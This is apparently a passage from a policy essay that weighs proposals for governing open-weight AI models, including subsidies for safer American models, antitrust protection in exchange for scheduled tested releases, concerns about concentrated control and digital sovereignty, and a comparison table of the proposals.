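Hedlin opposes a ban on open weights because he expects Chinese models to fill the gap. He proposes that the US instead produce open models that are good enough to win users and harder to misuse. The US has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity and leads in safety research, so he thinks it is well placed to develop protections that people can't easily remove, and could spread them through its own releases.

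Hedlin's main proposal is an advance market commitment, a promise to pay for a product that does not yet exist. The government would publish criteria for performance and safety, then pay any American developer whose open-weight model met them. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. He thinks the fund would need tens of billions of dollars, because investors are reluctant to back a company that gives its main product away.

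Donors used the same arrangement in 2009, when they promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease. A trial can show whether a vaccine works, but a test of a model's safeguards is less conclusive because attackers would study the results and try to remove the safeguards. The government could therefore pay for safeguards that pass its test and fail a year later. It could reduce this risk by holding back part of the money until outside teams had spent several months trying to break the safeguards, but that would delay payments that struggling developers need.

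A bigger problem is that a safer American model does not remove dangerous Chinese ones. Businesses might choose the American one because it was better or came from a supplier they trusted, which would reduce accidental user-side escape, where a company moves to a less protected model to save money. Attackers would still choose the most useful model with the fewest restrictions. Hedlin replies in part that if both countries publish leading open-weight models, each would give up something comparable by agreeing to safety standards. An American proposal that restricted only Chinese models would look like an attempt to weaken a competitor.

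Hedlin also suggests that closed developers sell distillation rights, so American open-weight developers could legally train on the outputs of the best closed models. That would help them catch up, but it could also pass on hacking skills and shorten the capability lag that defenders rely on. The contracts could exclude outputs on dangerous subjects, though that would again work better for biology than for hacking.

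### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

Leading labs want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they can cooperate against security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Gupta, Fuller and Speer, Manhattan Institute, 2026) proposes granting this protection to labs that commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule. Each version would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

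They say Chinese models are popular partly because American developers release open-weight models irregularly. A company that builds its product on open weights needs to know that a better version will follow, and American developers have not promised one. Regular releases would also let many hosts compete to offer the same American model, which would push its price down towards the cost of computing.

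The government could enforce the bargain by withdrawing antitrust protection from a lab that missed its releases or skipped an evaluation. But a lab could decline the offer. OpenAI and Anthropic would be helping to create cheaper competitors to their own products, and publishing weights could make the distillation they fear easier. They would accept only if they valued cooperation more than the business they expected to lose.

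The schedule could also put pressure on the evaluators. If a lab has promised a release by June and its model fails a safety test in May, everyone involved has a reason to find the remaining risk acceptable. Congress would need to let a lab miss a release for safety reasons without losing its protection, but also check that the lab was not using safety as an excuse to publish nothing.

Unlike the other proposals, antitrust protection could also relieve the pressure on closed developers to cut their safeguards. Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training partly because the commitment would have bound no other developer. Antitrust protection would let rivals agree on a common set of precautions with less legal risk. It could also protect agreements that suit them better than the public, such as slower releases or higher prices, so Congress would have to define the permitted subjects narrowly.

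### The danger of concentrated control

Opponents of restriction also fear that it would give too much power to the companies and governments that control closed models. In the Journal of Democracy article *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, describes a dissident planning a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her requests, and a government might demand them or a spy might steal them. Closed services also usually require a bank card, which excludes billions of people. Running an open-weight model on her own laptop avoids both problems.

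This case applies only to open-weight models that the dissident runs herself, because a host can see her requests just as a closed developer can. Gladstein admits that capable local AI is still at an early stage, and that models small enough for a phone cannot run the assistants activists need. A safety test that covered only the most capable models would not affect the models she can run now. That might soon change, because Muse Spark Open already runs on two expensive desktop computers, and a fixed threshold would eventually cover models that run on one laptop.

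Open weights matter to governments too. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the US and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed how they were building their models, 19 started from existing open weights, 17 trained from scratch and 4 did both. An American rule enforced through American repositories could cut off many of these countries without giving them a say. In *Where the Weight Lies* (2026), Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers ask what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty and question whether anyone could implement one.

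A country that relies on another country's open weights is only partly independent. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that uncritical use of Chinese models would replace one dependency with another. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the free models to Huawei's strategy in telecoms, with China making its money and gaining influence from everything sold around the models. Still, a country that has downloaded a model can keep it even if relations with the supplier collapse, although it depends on the supplier for the next version. A country that uses a closed API can lose the current version overnight, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June.

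Duties on repositories could concentrate power in another way. Gladstein reports that Nvidia has acquired Hugging Face, so a law requiring the site to check models would let Nvidia, which has its own models, decide whether to admit its rivals' models. Government testers would have different incentives, but they might delay a model for political reasons, and the secrecy of the federal review would make that hard to detect.

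Lawmakers could reduce these dangers by limiting tests to specified severe harms, publishing the standard and the reasons for each refusal, and allowing appeals to a court. These limits would make it harder for officials or companies to use safety rules against critics and competitors, but they would also let some risky models through. They would not satisfy anyone who believes no government should decide which models people may download.

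### How far each proposal would reach

The proposals could work together. A government might test new models, pay for safer alternatives and require hosts to monitor their customers. The table covers each proposal separately, on the assumption of reasonable enforcement.

| Proposal | User-side escape | Developer-side escape | Malicious use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same capability tests for open and closed models | Reduces it for new models from developers the government can reach | Stops escape by publishing weights, but not by operating abroad | Delays some dangerous models |
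| Market access enforced through repositories and hosts | Stops much of it among businesses, but not among people with private copies | Deters developers that want American customers | Makes access harder and costlier |
| Compulsory tiered release | Reduces it for new models | Stops early publication where the law applies | Delays access and catches some dangers before publication |
| American export controls | Has little effect on foreign models already available | Could stop American developers from publishing | Chip controls may delay foreign models |
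| Chinese export controls | Could reduce the supply of new Chinese models | Could stop Chinese developers from publishing | Helps only if approval depends on safety |
| Bans in government procurement | Affects only agencies and contractors | Has little effect | Has almost no effect |
| Public support for safer American open models | Gives businesses a safer alternative | Has no direct effect | Has little effect, and could help attackers if the tests are weak |
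| Antitrust protection for scheduled, tested releases | Gives businesses a safer alternative | Binds only labs that accept the bargain | Has little effect, and could help attackers if the tests are weak |
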